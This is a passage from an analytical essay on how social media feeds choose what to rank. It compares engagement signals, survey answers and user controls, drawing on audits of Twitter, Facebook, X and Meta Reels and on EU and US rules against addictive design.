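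An operator who dislikes hostility can get this improvement while giving up almost nothing, but users did not ask for it in their answers. Suppose a user says yes to 13 of her 20 tweets. There are 286 ways to choose ten of those 13, and her answers give no reason to prefer any of them. The operator could choose at random, or take the newest, the ones most likely to keep her reading or the least hostile. Choosing the least hostile serves a further aim, calmer political discussion. In the summary of an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues named "sociopolitical outcomes" as something to balance against engagement and stated preferences, which suggests that they also saw it as a separate aim.

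This aim is also open to dispute, because the survey counted anger or frustration with a person or group on the other side as hostility. A furious tweet about a senator's vote would therefore lose the same half point as a slur.

A defender of the variant could argue that users want less hostility and would say so if asked more generally. Milli and colleagues cite research by Steve Rathje and his co-authors, who found that American adults think platforms amplify negative, emotional and hostile content but shouldn't. This finding gives the variant some support, but it fits poorly with users' answers about individual tweets. A person can sincerely oppose divisive content and still enjoy a cruel joke about a politician she can't stand. Both are stated preferences, and an operator may learn about one or the other depending on whether he asks about feeds in general or one tweet at a time.

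### Friends' posts on Facebook

On Twitter, ranking by stated preference increased the share of political tweets that came from users' own side. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of favouritism on Facebook and found that ranking by stated preference would reduce it.

Researchers interviewed 662 American Facebook users over Zoom while the users shared their screens. Among the first 60 items in their feed, each user rated the posts that came from people, on a scale from 1 (could skip) to 7 (definitely wanted to see). The interviewers recorded what race the author of each post appeared to be. Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook placed those from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the gap was 1.11 places.

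For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the posts each had most recently reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had interacted with. A feed that followed users' ratings would have favoured their own race less than Facebook's did.

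Agan and colleagues think this happens because people scroll quickly, and quick choices show more prejudice than careful ones. They tested the idea by asking 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers whose names suggested their race and gender. Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if its recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those with plenty of time. But in a second experiment, with 753 white men, they found no significant favouritism at either speed.

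They also report no detectable favouritism in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully than posts. However, they asked users how familiar each suggested person was, not how much they wanted to befriend them. Familiarity is a rough substitute for preference, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the ratings of posts.

Stated preferences reduce favouritism on Facebook but not on Twitter, perhaps because people prefer their own political side deliberately, as Milli and colleagues suggest. A Democrat who thinks it over may still want fewer Republican tweets, but she might be dismayed to learn that she scrolls past her Black friends' posts. Content probably matters too, since a tweet's politics are part of what it says, while a friend's race usually has little to do with her holiday photographs.

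People may also flatter themselves in surveys. Few Americans mind admitting that they would rather not hear from the other party, but many would be ashamed to admit a racial preference. Agan and colleagues answer that participants did not know the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race or bias. They also argue that a user would have had to keep a running tally of her ratings to hide a prejudice. The first point is reassuring, but a user who feels slightly watched can add a point to a Black friend's post without keeping a tally.

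Both explanations fit the ratings. Under either one, asking people what they want removes only the favouritism they don't endorse or won't admit to. An operator might welcome this for race, but add a penalty for hostility because users' answers didn't give the result he wanted for politics. He would then be judging the rankings by their effects rather than deferring to what users say.

### What the questions measured

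The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Agan and colleagues reminded users that there were more posts than Facebook could show them, which invites them to be choosy. Milli and colleagues gave no such reminder, and asked about "tweets like" the one on the screen, which could mean tweets by the same author, on the same subject or in the same tone. They also asked this question last, after the user had said how angry the tweet made her and, if it was political, whether its author was being hostile. Answering those questions first may have made her less willing to say she wanted more like it. Because hostile tweets were more common in the engagement feed, the order of the questions could account for part of the gap in ratings of political tweets.

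The researchers checked some of the other answers by having OpenAI's language model GPT-4 judge the anger and hostility in the same tweets, and it gave similar results. Answers about what a user wants to see can't be checked this way, because the tweet contains nothing to compare them with.

Surveys also cover only some users. Participants in the Twitter audit had to install an extension and answer questions for about half an hour, for which they were paid $10. About 77% leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Records of behaviour cover everyone who uses an app, but they also represent users unevenly, because a user who comments 50 times a day leaves far more evidence of what she likes than one who only reads.

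As in the experiment on ideal preferences, some people may have formed their preferences only when asked. The instructions in the Twitter audit allowed up to a minute or two for each tweet, far longer than most people spend on a tweet as they scroll. A preference formed after a minute's thought may be closer to a reflective one than a click is. But an operator who ranks by such answers gives priority to what a user prefers when she stops to think, which she rarely does when she opens the app.

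Questions about single items also fail to capture regret about how many items someone watched. The woman who watched ten videos in bed might have said yes to every one, because each was funny, and still have regretted watching so many. To learn this, an operator would have to ask about the whole evening, perhaps the next morning, and might then receive ten favourable ratings and one complaint from the same person.

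### "Wants" and "shoulds"

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues describe such conflicts as between "wants", which are most rewarding immediately, and "shoulds", which are most rewarding in the long term. They say Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream the lowbrow ones the algorithm recommends. In their view, algorithms learn wants because they observe people at the moment of choice, not before or after.

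By this definition, a "should" is whatever proves more rewarding in the long term, but a watch list records only what people expected to be worth watching. Someone who never starts the four-hour film on her list may have been lazy, or she may have learned what she likes. Saving a film is also a behaviour, so if watch lists show users' "shoulds", behaviour can reveal them, and an operator could serve them without a survey by giving more weight to saved films.

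Morewedge and colleagues also imagine people who value learning about the economy and the climate but read sports news because it is all they can manage after work. They offer this as a case in which behaviour may misrepresent what people prefer. It may, but sports news may also be the right choice for a tired person, and showing her climate news at that hour because she says she values it would mean taking her answer too literally.

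Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining stated preferences with behaviour, rather than replacing one with the other, and running experiments to find out where they diverge. People can report that they would rather have nachos than salad, but often can't say how they came to prefer them. In one experiment that Morewedge and colleagues cite, people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it 22% less afterwards and reported greater well-being. This is useful evidence about regretted use, because participants had tried the alternative. But an operator who relies on the gain in well-being is judging the feed by how people feel, as a hedonist would, rather than by what they prefer.

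### Stated values and replies on X

The newest audit suggests that the kind of user behaviour considered matters as much as the choice between behaviour and survey answers. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The users reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model rated how strongly each post expressed them.

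Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to go against users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the mismatch was again clear for Democrats, but there was a slight match for Republicans.

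Users thought the feed fit their values better than it did. When Epstein and colleagues asked them which values they thought the algorithm promoted, the answers on average slightly matched the users' own values. An operator who only asked people whether the feed suited their values would therefore have missed much of the problem.

Part of the explanation may be that people reply to posts they disagree with. Posts that users liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but those they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user replies to posts because they annoy her, such a formula will show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation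 causally. The evidence on users' own behaviour is also thin, consisting of 961 actions by 149 people.

A person's values are not the same as what she asks a feed to show her. Someone who cares deeply about helping others may use X for football scores, or follow politicians she dislikes to keep track of what they are doing. A feed selected only to match her values might bore her or leave her badly informed.

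### Are answers more neutral than clicks?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, criticize recommenders for predicting clicks when the goal is to identify preferences. An operator who switched to surveys would be predicting answers with the same goal. Survey answers give more weight to preferences that people can put into words, are willing to admit and endorse on reflection, while clicks give more weight to whatever catches the eye or starts an argument. Relying on either therefore favors some preferences over others. The operator must also choose which behavior to count, such as likes or replies, or whether to ask users about single tweets or their feeds in general.

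The choice between engagement and survey answers matters little where the two agree. On Twitter they agreed only weakly, since the engagement ranking kept people on the platform for longer but matched their survey answers hardly better than a newest-first list did. Surveys have one advantage where the two disagree, because a user who answers a survey about her feed knows she is saying what she wants to see, whereas a user who replies to an insult may not realize that her reply will bring more insults into her feed. This is a good reason to give survey answers more weight than replies, and it doesn't require the operator to judge which feed is better for her. But it rests on the principle that people should have a knowing say in what a feed shows them, which the operator has to adopt independently of the data.

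## How platforms choose their objectives, and what designers and regulators say

After choosing which signals to trust, such as likes, replies or survey answers, an operator still has to decide how much weight to give each one. In the simplified scoring formula that Brown takes from Thorburn and colleagues, a like is worth one point, a comment three and a share ten.

### Two posts and one set of predictions

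Suppose an app has room for one more post at the top of our user's feed. Post A is a photograph of a friend's new baby, and post B is a neighbour's complaint about a cycle lane. They differ only in how likely she is to react to them:

| | Like | Comment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With the weights in the formula, A scores 0.20 + (3 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.36 and B scores 0.05 + (3 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.55, so the app shows her the cycle lane post. If every reaction counts the same, A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.17, so she sees the baby post, even though the predictions are the same in both cases. If a share counts the same as a like, B ranks first once a comment counts for more than 1.75 likes.

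Writing a comment takes effort, which suggests that the user felt strongly about the post. An engineer might therefore argue that comments should count for more, but the user may have commented because the post infuriated her.

More data won't settle the weights either, partly because people's behavior depends on the ranking they see. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists on a site that listed the songs by number of downloads. A song with a few early downloads rose up the list and attracted more. A song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site, and its quality, as measured in a control condition, was a poor predictor of its popularity.

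The best reply to the charge that the weights are arbitrary is that a company can test them. It can give different weights to different groups of users and keep the set that does best. But staff still have to decide what "best" means. One set of weights might bring more people back the next day, while equal weights get better answers when the app asks people whether their time was well spent. The experiment would measure both effects, and staff would then have to choose between return visits and survey answers. That choice is at least easier to discuss in public, because many more people have a view on whether an app should aim to bring them back every day than on whether a comment is worth three likes.

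### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would give priority to posts that start conversations and meaningful interactions between people (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Zuckerberg explained the change by saying that his team felt responsible for making its services "good for people's well-being" (quoted in Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018, *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*). He told his product teams to shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions.

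This was a claim about welfare, made less than two years after Mosseri had written that the company aimed to show each person what they most wanted to see. The claim was reasonable, since most theories of welfare count friendship as good for people in one way or another. But welfare may not have been the only motive. According to Flow's *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, Facebook redesigned the feed in the face of falling engagement.

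Staff then had to turn "meaningful" into numbers. *Flow* quotes the list of weights that the *Wall Street Journal* published:

- A like was worth 1 point.
- A reaction, such as an angry or laughing face, was worth 5, and so was a reshare without any text.
- A significant comment, a message or a reshare with text was worth 30.

The score also depended on how the people involved were connected, for example whether they were friends. If we apply these weights to the two posts, counting every comment as significant and every share as one without text, the baby post scores 0.85 and the cycle lane post scores 3.15.

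Facebook chose its first weights quickly, according to an internal note from December 2017 reported by CNN. The team had adopted the new goal in November, and the question in the note was how it could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in little more than a month. A spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had led to the change and that Facebook had tested various versions before launch. Both accounts may be true, but tests of how people behave under different weights can't show that a comment is worth thirty likes to the person who reads the post.

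Nieman Lab (2021) reports that a reaction earned 5 points because it signals a greater emotional impression than a like. That is plausible, but anger is an emotional impression too. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its posts about animals and self-care. Peretti had a commercial interest, and one publisher's experience doesn't establish what the change did to feeds in general. But his example shows how the score could fail to measure what it was meant to measure, because a stranger's furious comment could count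 as a meaningful interaction.

In an undated internal document, Facebook staff proposed to remove one prediction about sharing from the ranking of all posts, because removing it had "proven effects on misinformation". The company had already removed it for posts about health and civic matters. The staff planned to check how the change would affect misinformation, inflammatory content and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". Zuckerberg had introduced MSI, or meaningful social interactions, for the sake of people's well-being, but in this document the staff treated it as a measure of growth.

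The 2018 feed served the revealed preference that people show when they react and talk to each other. Executives chose that preference partly because they thought talking was better for people than passively reading or watching. A user who likes to read quietly about animals had no part in the decision.

### Stars, regret and interests

YouTube also changed its target in 2012, when it began to favour videos that people watched for longer over those that got the most clicks, because misleading thumbnails can attract clicks. It later started asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It uses their answers to predict how everyone else would rate what they watch, and it counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued". This gives more weight to what viewers say they prefer, but YouTube's staff chose to ask about individual videos and to set the threshold at four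 stars. A threshold of three would count more of the same viewing as valued.

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has said that it should maximise "unregretted user-seconds". This combines a revealed preference, the time users spend, with a reflective one, whether they regret spending it. The total depends on when the platform asks about regret and how it words the question. Suppose our user's ten videos lasted a minute each. If the app asks about each video as it ends, she regrets none of them, and the evening counts as 600 unregretted seconds. If it asks the next morning how many she would rather have skipped, she says eight, and the evening counts as 120. A platform's ranking may also fall short of its stated goal, as the Twitter audit suggested a few months after Musk's purchase.

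Facebook has since built surveys into the ranking of Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the method:

1. Each day the app picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, about a video the user has just seen, how well it matches her interests on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Engineers correct for the fact that some kinds of people answer more often than others, and reduce the answers to two classes, match or no match.
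3. They train a small model to predict the answer. Its inputs include the predictions that the main ranking model already makes, such as how likely the user is to like the video.
4. The result becomes one more term in the final score. Videos with a high predicted match move up a little, and those with a low one move down.

Meta had previously used rules of thumb to guess users' interests. When these rules classed a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

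Users seem to have got more of what they say interests them, which is an improvement by the standard of stated preference. But the survey question is about single videos, so we can't tell from the answers whether someone watched too many. Engagement also rose, so the company gave up nothing. Meta reports that every use of the model improved its most important measure of retention, which is how many users keep coming back. The results therefore don't show what Meta would do if using a survey question made people happier with their feeds but less likely to return.

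### Choosing the question that predicts return visits

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another group of researchers at Meta, directly compared three survey questions. They asked users of a large social media platform in 18 countries one of the questions about a video they had just been shown. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day, first from behaviour and other background data alone, and then with the answer to one question added.

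| Question added | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |

Only the first question made a statistically significant difference, so the researchers built their ranking on it. In a 14-day experiment, that ranking reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.4%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, which matters only on a very large platform.

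Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to measuring a reflective preference. The researchers chose a different one because they wanted a signal that predicts return visits. Users answer the chosen question by forecasting their own behaviour, and people can forecast behaviour they dislike. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, asked how likely he is to come back for more, would truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues present their method as a step towards systems that fit users' stated interests and values, but it fits what users expect to do. The two often match, and the fall in complaints suggests that they did here. The researchers acknowledge that two weeks of data can't show whether users benefit in the longer run.

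The result doesn't show that a company would lose visitors by ranking videos on whether they were worth people's time. The question about interests predicted next-day return hardly better than the question about time, yet Meta says retention improved when it added the interests question to the Reels ranking. A signal that poorly predicts who will return the next day can still identify videos that make people more likely to return.

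### Buttons, outside services and plain words

Surveys let users state their views, but the company still chooses the questions. Controls give users more of a say. Meta has offered "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook posts, and notes that some people like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content. Such a response would be hard to interpret from likes alone, because the person may have liked a friend's post out of politeness, or enjoyed it and regretted enjoying it. In October 2025 Facebook updated its Reels recommendations and the options around them, including a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

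Pressing such a button shows what a user wants more clearly than a click does, but the company decides how much the button changes. Stray and colleagues point out that feeling in control can differ from being in control. Controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied, and users may not notice the effects of controls that do a great deal. An operator who judged a button by how satisfied users were with it could therefore end up keeping one that does nothing.

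Brown discusses two larger changes. One is "middleware", a proposal by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama under which outside organisations would rank a platform's content and users would choose which organisation's ranking to use. For example, a group of universities might offer a feed that favours reliable sources. The other is a recommender that people can instruct in ordinary language, like the small systems that researchers have tried on Bluesky. Users could make requests that they can't make with buttons, such as "Show me my sister's videos first, and nothing that starts by itself after eleven."

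Both would move much of the choice from the company to the user, but the operator would still have to set a default and a rule for what happens when users change their instructions.

### A boardroom argument about metrics

Some researchers have wanted recommenders to go further and help people change. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* discusses applications that would support users' "better selves". Such an application would have to predict what people should choose to become healthier, fitter, more sustainable or culturally aware. Many users want to be fitter, but living sustainably is mainly good for other people, and someone can be content without much cultural awareness. Designers who included sustainability and cultural awareness as aims for everybody would therefore be relying on their own ideals.

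Lyngs and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with an invented meeting at Gamaface, a company whose software suggests what three billion people should do next. The chief executive wants one metric for the whole business and insists that the company must remain "a neutral platform". Randy, a libertarian, says that people who keep watching cat videos should get more of them. Harald, who studies users, objects that the company knows how to exploit people's impulses. Nichola, the ethicist, would nudge users towards poetry, which Randy calls patronising.

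Each of them then has to propose something the company could measure. The table applies their proposals to our user's evening.

| Metric | Proposed by | What it would favour for our user | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, checked by asking now and then whether she is doing what she most wants to do | Randy | Probably ten videos, if it asks at midnight | She may regret it later |
| How much she regrets when she reviews her past activity | Harald | Two videos or five, depending on how carefully she reviews it | It overrides what she wants now, and people can regret good choices |
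| What similar but more experienced users chose and did not regret | Nichola | Whatever older users with her habits report | She may not be like them |
| How well her life fits what experts, or a philosophy she picks, say is good | Nichola | More sleep and more contact with her sister, on most accounts | Experts disagree, and she may not want guidance |

Randy's metric is more careful than ranking by viewing time, since it lets an addict say that he would rather be doing something else. Nichola's remark about regret is also good. A person who regrets an evening doesn't know whether she would have regretted the alternative more, and a person without regrets may not know what she missed. Both problems apply to Musk's unregretted seconds and to Harald's proposal.

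The meeting ends without a decision. Lyngs and colleagues conclude that every metric embodies assumptions about human nature and ultimately about the good life. Even so, they think that simply equating what people want with clicks or time spent is clearly worse than the alternatives. They would let users choose whether the system infers their preferences by Randy's, Harald's or Nichola's method.

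Their conclusion seems slightly too strong, because an operator can adopt Randy's metric out of respect for autonomy, without holding any view of what makes a life good.

### Anchoring on "See less often"

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) propose a way to set the weights that makes the designer's judgement explicit and leaves the rest to statistics. They treat an item's value to a user as something that can't be observed directly but can be inferred from her behaviour, much as psychologists treat intelligence or depression. An item's score is the probability that she values it, given everything she did with it.

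The designer connects the hidden quantity to the data by picking one "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning he is confident about. Milli and her co-authors tested the method on Twitter's notifications and used the "See less often" button as the anchor. They assumed that users who press it don't value the tweet.

An invented example shows how one anchor can be used to interpret other behaviour. Suppose users value half of all tweets. They reply to 2% of all tweets, but to only 0.4% of those they reject with the button. If the rejected tweets are typical of all the tweets users don't value, the reply rate for valued tweets must be 3.6%, because 3.6 and 0.4 average 2. If a user replies to a tweet, the probability that she values it is then 3.6/(3.6 + 0.4), or 90%.

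This reasoning runs into a problem with clicks, because people often open a tweet to find out whether they want it. Suppose they click on 30% of all tweets and on 40% of those they go on to reject. The same calculation gives a click rate of 20% for valued tweets, so a click lowers the probability that they value the tweet from 50% to 33%. Similarly, in the researchers' first realistic model of Twitter, a click implied a 32% chance that the user valued the tweet. The researchers judged this unreasonable and added the fact that people tend to click before they reject, which raised the estimate to 65%. The revised model gave 77% for watching a video and 93% for replying.

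The method has a clear advantage over weights that a committee sets in a month, since anyone can examine its assumptions. Milli and colleagues say that it confronts designers with a normative question about what they value, and they decline to judge the result by engagement. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The researchers judged their first figure for clicks wrong because they expected a click to be a good sign. To get an estimate at all, they also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had picked. They warn that this step needs care, because an algorithm built to attract clicks may attract them for reasons other than value.

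The choice of anchor matters most. Pressing "See less often" shows that a user rejects something and is willing to say so. Someone who enjoys gossip and wishes she didn't may never press it, and the model will then count gossip as something she values. People who reply in anger may not press it either, which could help explain the 93%. With a different anchor, such as a next-morning survey, the same mathematics would produce a different ranking. Milli and her co-authors acknowledge that the designer can give "value" subtly different meanings by choosing the anchor and the structure of the model.

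### Can anyone measure whether a feed serves its users?

An engineer at a subscription service might doubt that this debate is useful. People surely prefer his recommendations to a random selection, so the system serves them to that extent. He doesn't know what he would measure to show more than that, since few subscribers rate anything or use the controls. If he ranked by what people say they want and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether the ranking was bad or they had been wrong about what they wanted. His company earns its money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so it already has a reason to offer something people think is worth paying for.

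The last point is strong because people usually decide whether to keep a subscription when they aren't tempted to watch something, so the decision is probably better evidence of what they value than their watching a tenth episode in one night. But because it is a single decision about the whole service, it can't show which of two rankings serves a subscriber better if she would pay for either. Some people also keep paying for subscriptions they have forgotten. A company could test whether users are better off with the recommender by removing it for a group of them for a month, but it would still have to decide what counts as better off.

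Stray and colleagues, who include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, think that designers can't avoid judging what is good for users by aiming only to prevent harm, since it may be impossible to build a recommender that avoids "bad" without also defining "good". They collected possible values from earlier lists and from a survey and workshop with about 40 people in research, business and civil society. These values conflict. For example, a platform that respects privacy won't try to infer that a user has a disease, even when finding out early might help her. They offer no formula for resolving such conflicts, and say that finding better ways for the affected groups to resolve them is an open problem.

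Lerman is more critical of current practice. She argues that systems trained to predict behaviour will come to favour impulsive reactions even if nobody intends it, because quick emotional responses are more frequent and consistent than considered ones, and therefore easier to predict. She asks researchers to distinguish between what people do, what they prefer and what they value, and to measure reflective preferences and well-being directly. Her paper proposes a framework but does not test it, and she notes that researchers still dispute how far social media causes poor mental health.

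### Regulators and addictive design

European regulators have begun to treat a feed's objective as something companies may not choose entirely by themselves. IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to avoid "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, effects on mental health and disrupted sleep. The Act doesn't forbid addictive design outright.

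On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender among the addictive features. It says TikTok did not adequately assess how these could harm the physical and mental well-being of its users, including minors and vulnerable adults. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026). If the Commission confirms them, TikTok's owner ByteDance could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (PPC Land, *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*, 2026).

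"Our users want it" is a weak defence against this charge for two reasons. First, the law covers health, so sleep and mental health count even if a user would trade them for another hour of videos, just as they would for an objective-list theorist. Second, the Commission doubts that users do want it. In the text that appears in IPJOIN's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, it argues that constantly rewarding users with new content shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. On this view, a user who goes on to a tenth video isn't showing a preference worth respecting, and even someone who believes that welfare consists in satisfying preferences could agree.

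Preventing compulsion and preventing lost sleep lead to different rules for an adult who knows what she is doing. If the aim is to prevent compulsion, TikTok should be free to show her ten videos once it has made sure that she can easily stop. But she still loses sleep if she calmly decides to stay up, and a rule that stops her for her own sake is paternalistic. Overriding children's choices is easier to justify, since few people think a twelve-year-old is the best judge of his own bedtime.

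The changes the Commission wants would apply to all users. Spotmedia's *The European Commission urges TikTok to abandon infinite scrolling* lists them as disabling features such as infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. The Commission considers TikTok's present time-management tools too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the evidence from *Digital Addiction* that people often extended the limits they had set for themselves. But a nurse who watches videos from two to three in the morning after a late shift may be resting as she planned, and a compulsory night-time break would interrupt her as well as people who can't put the phone down.

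American states have concentrated on children. Laws that New York and California passed in 2024 restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. They define such a feed, roughly, as one that selects posts using information about the user or her device. Neither definition requires evidence that a particular feed is hard to stop using. Both laws exempt material the minor has asked for, such as posts from accounts she follows. They therefore put what she explicitly requests ahead of what a company infers from her behaviour, and let her parents decide whether she may see the rest.

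Technology companies have challenged such laws as restrictions on speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards. The Court expressly left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave and give them what they appear to want. A company that claims this kind of neutrality to avoid responsibility for its ranking can therefore weaken its argument that the ranking is protected speech.
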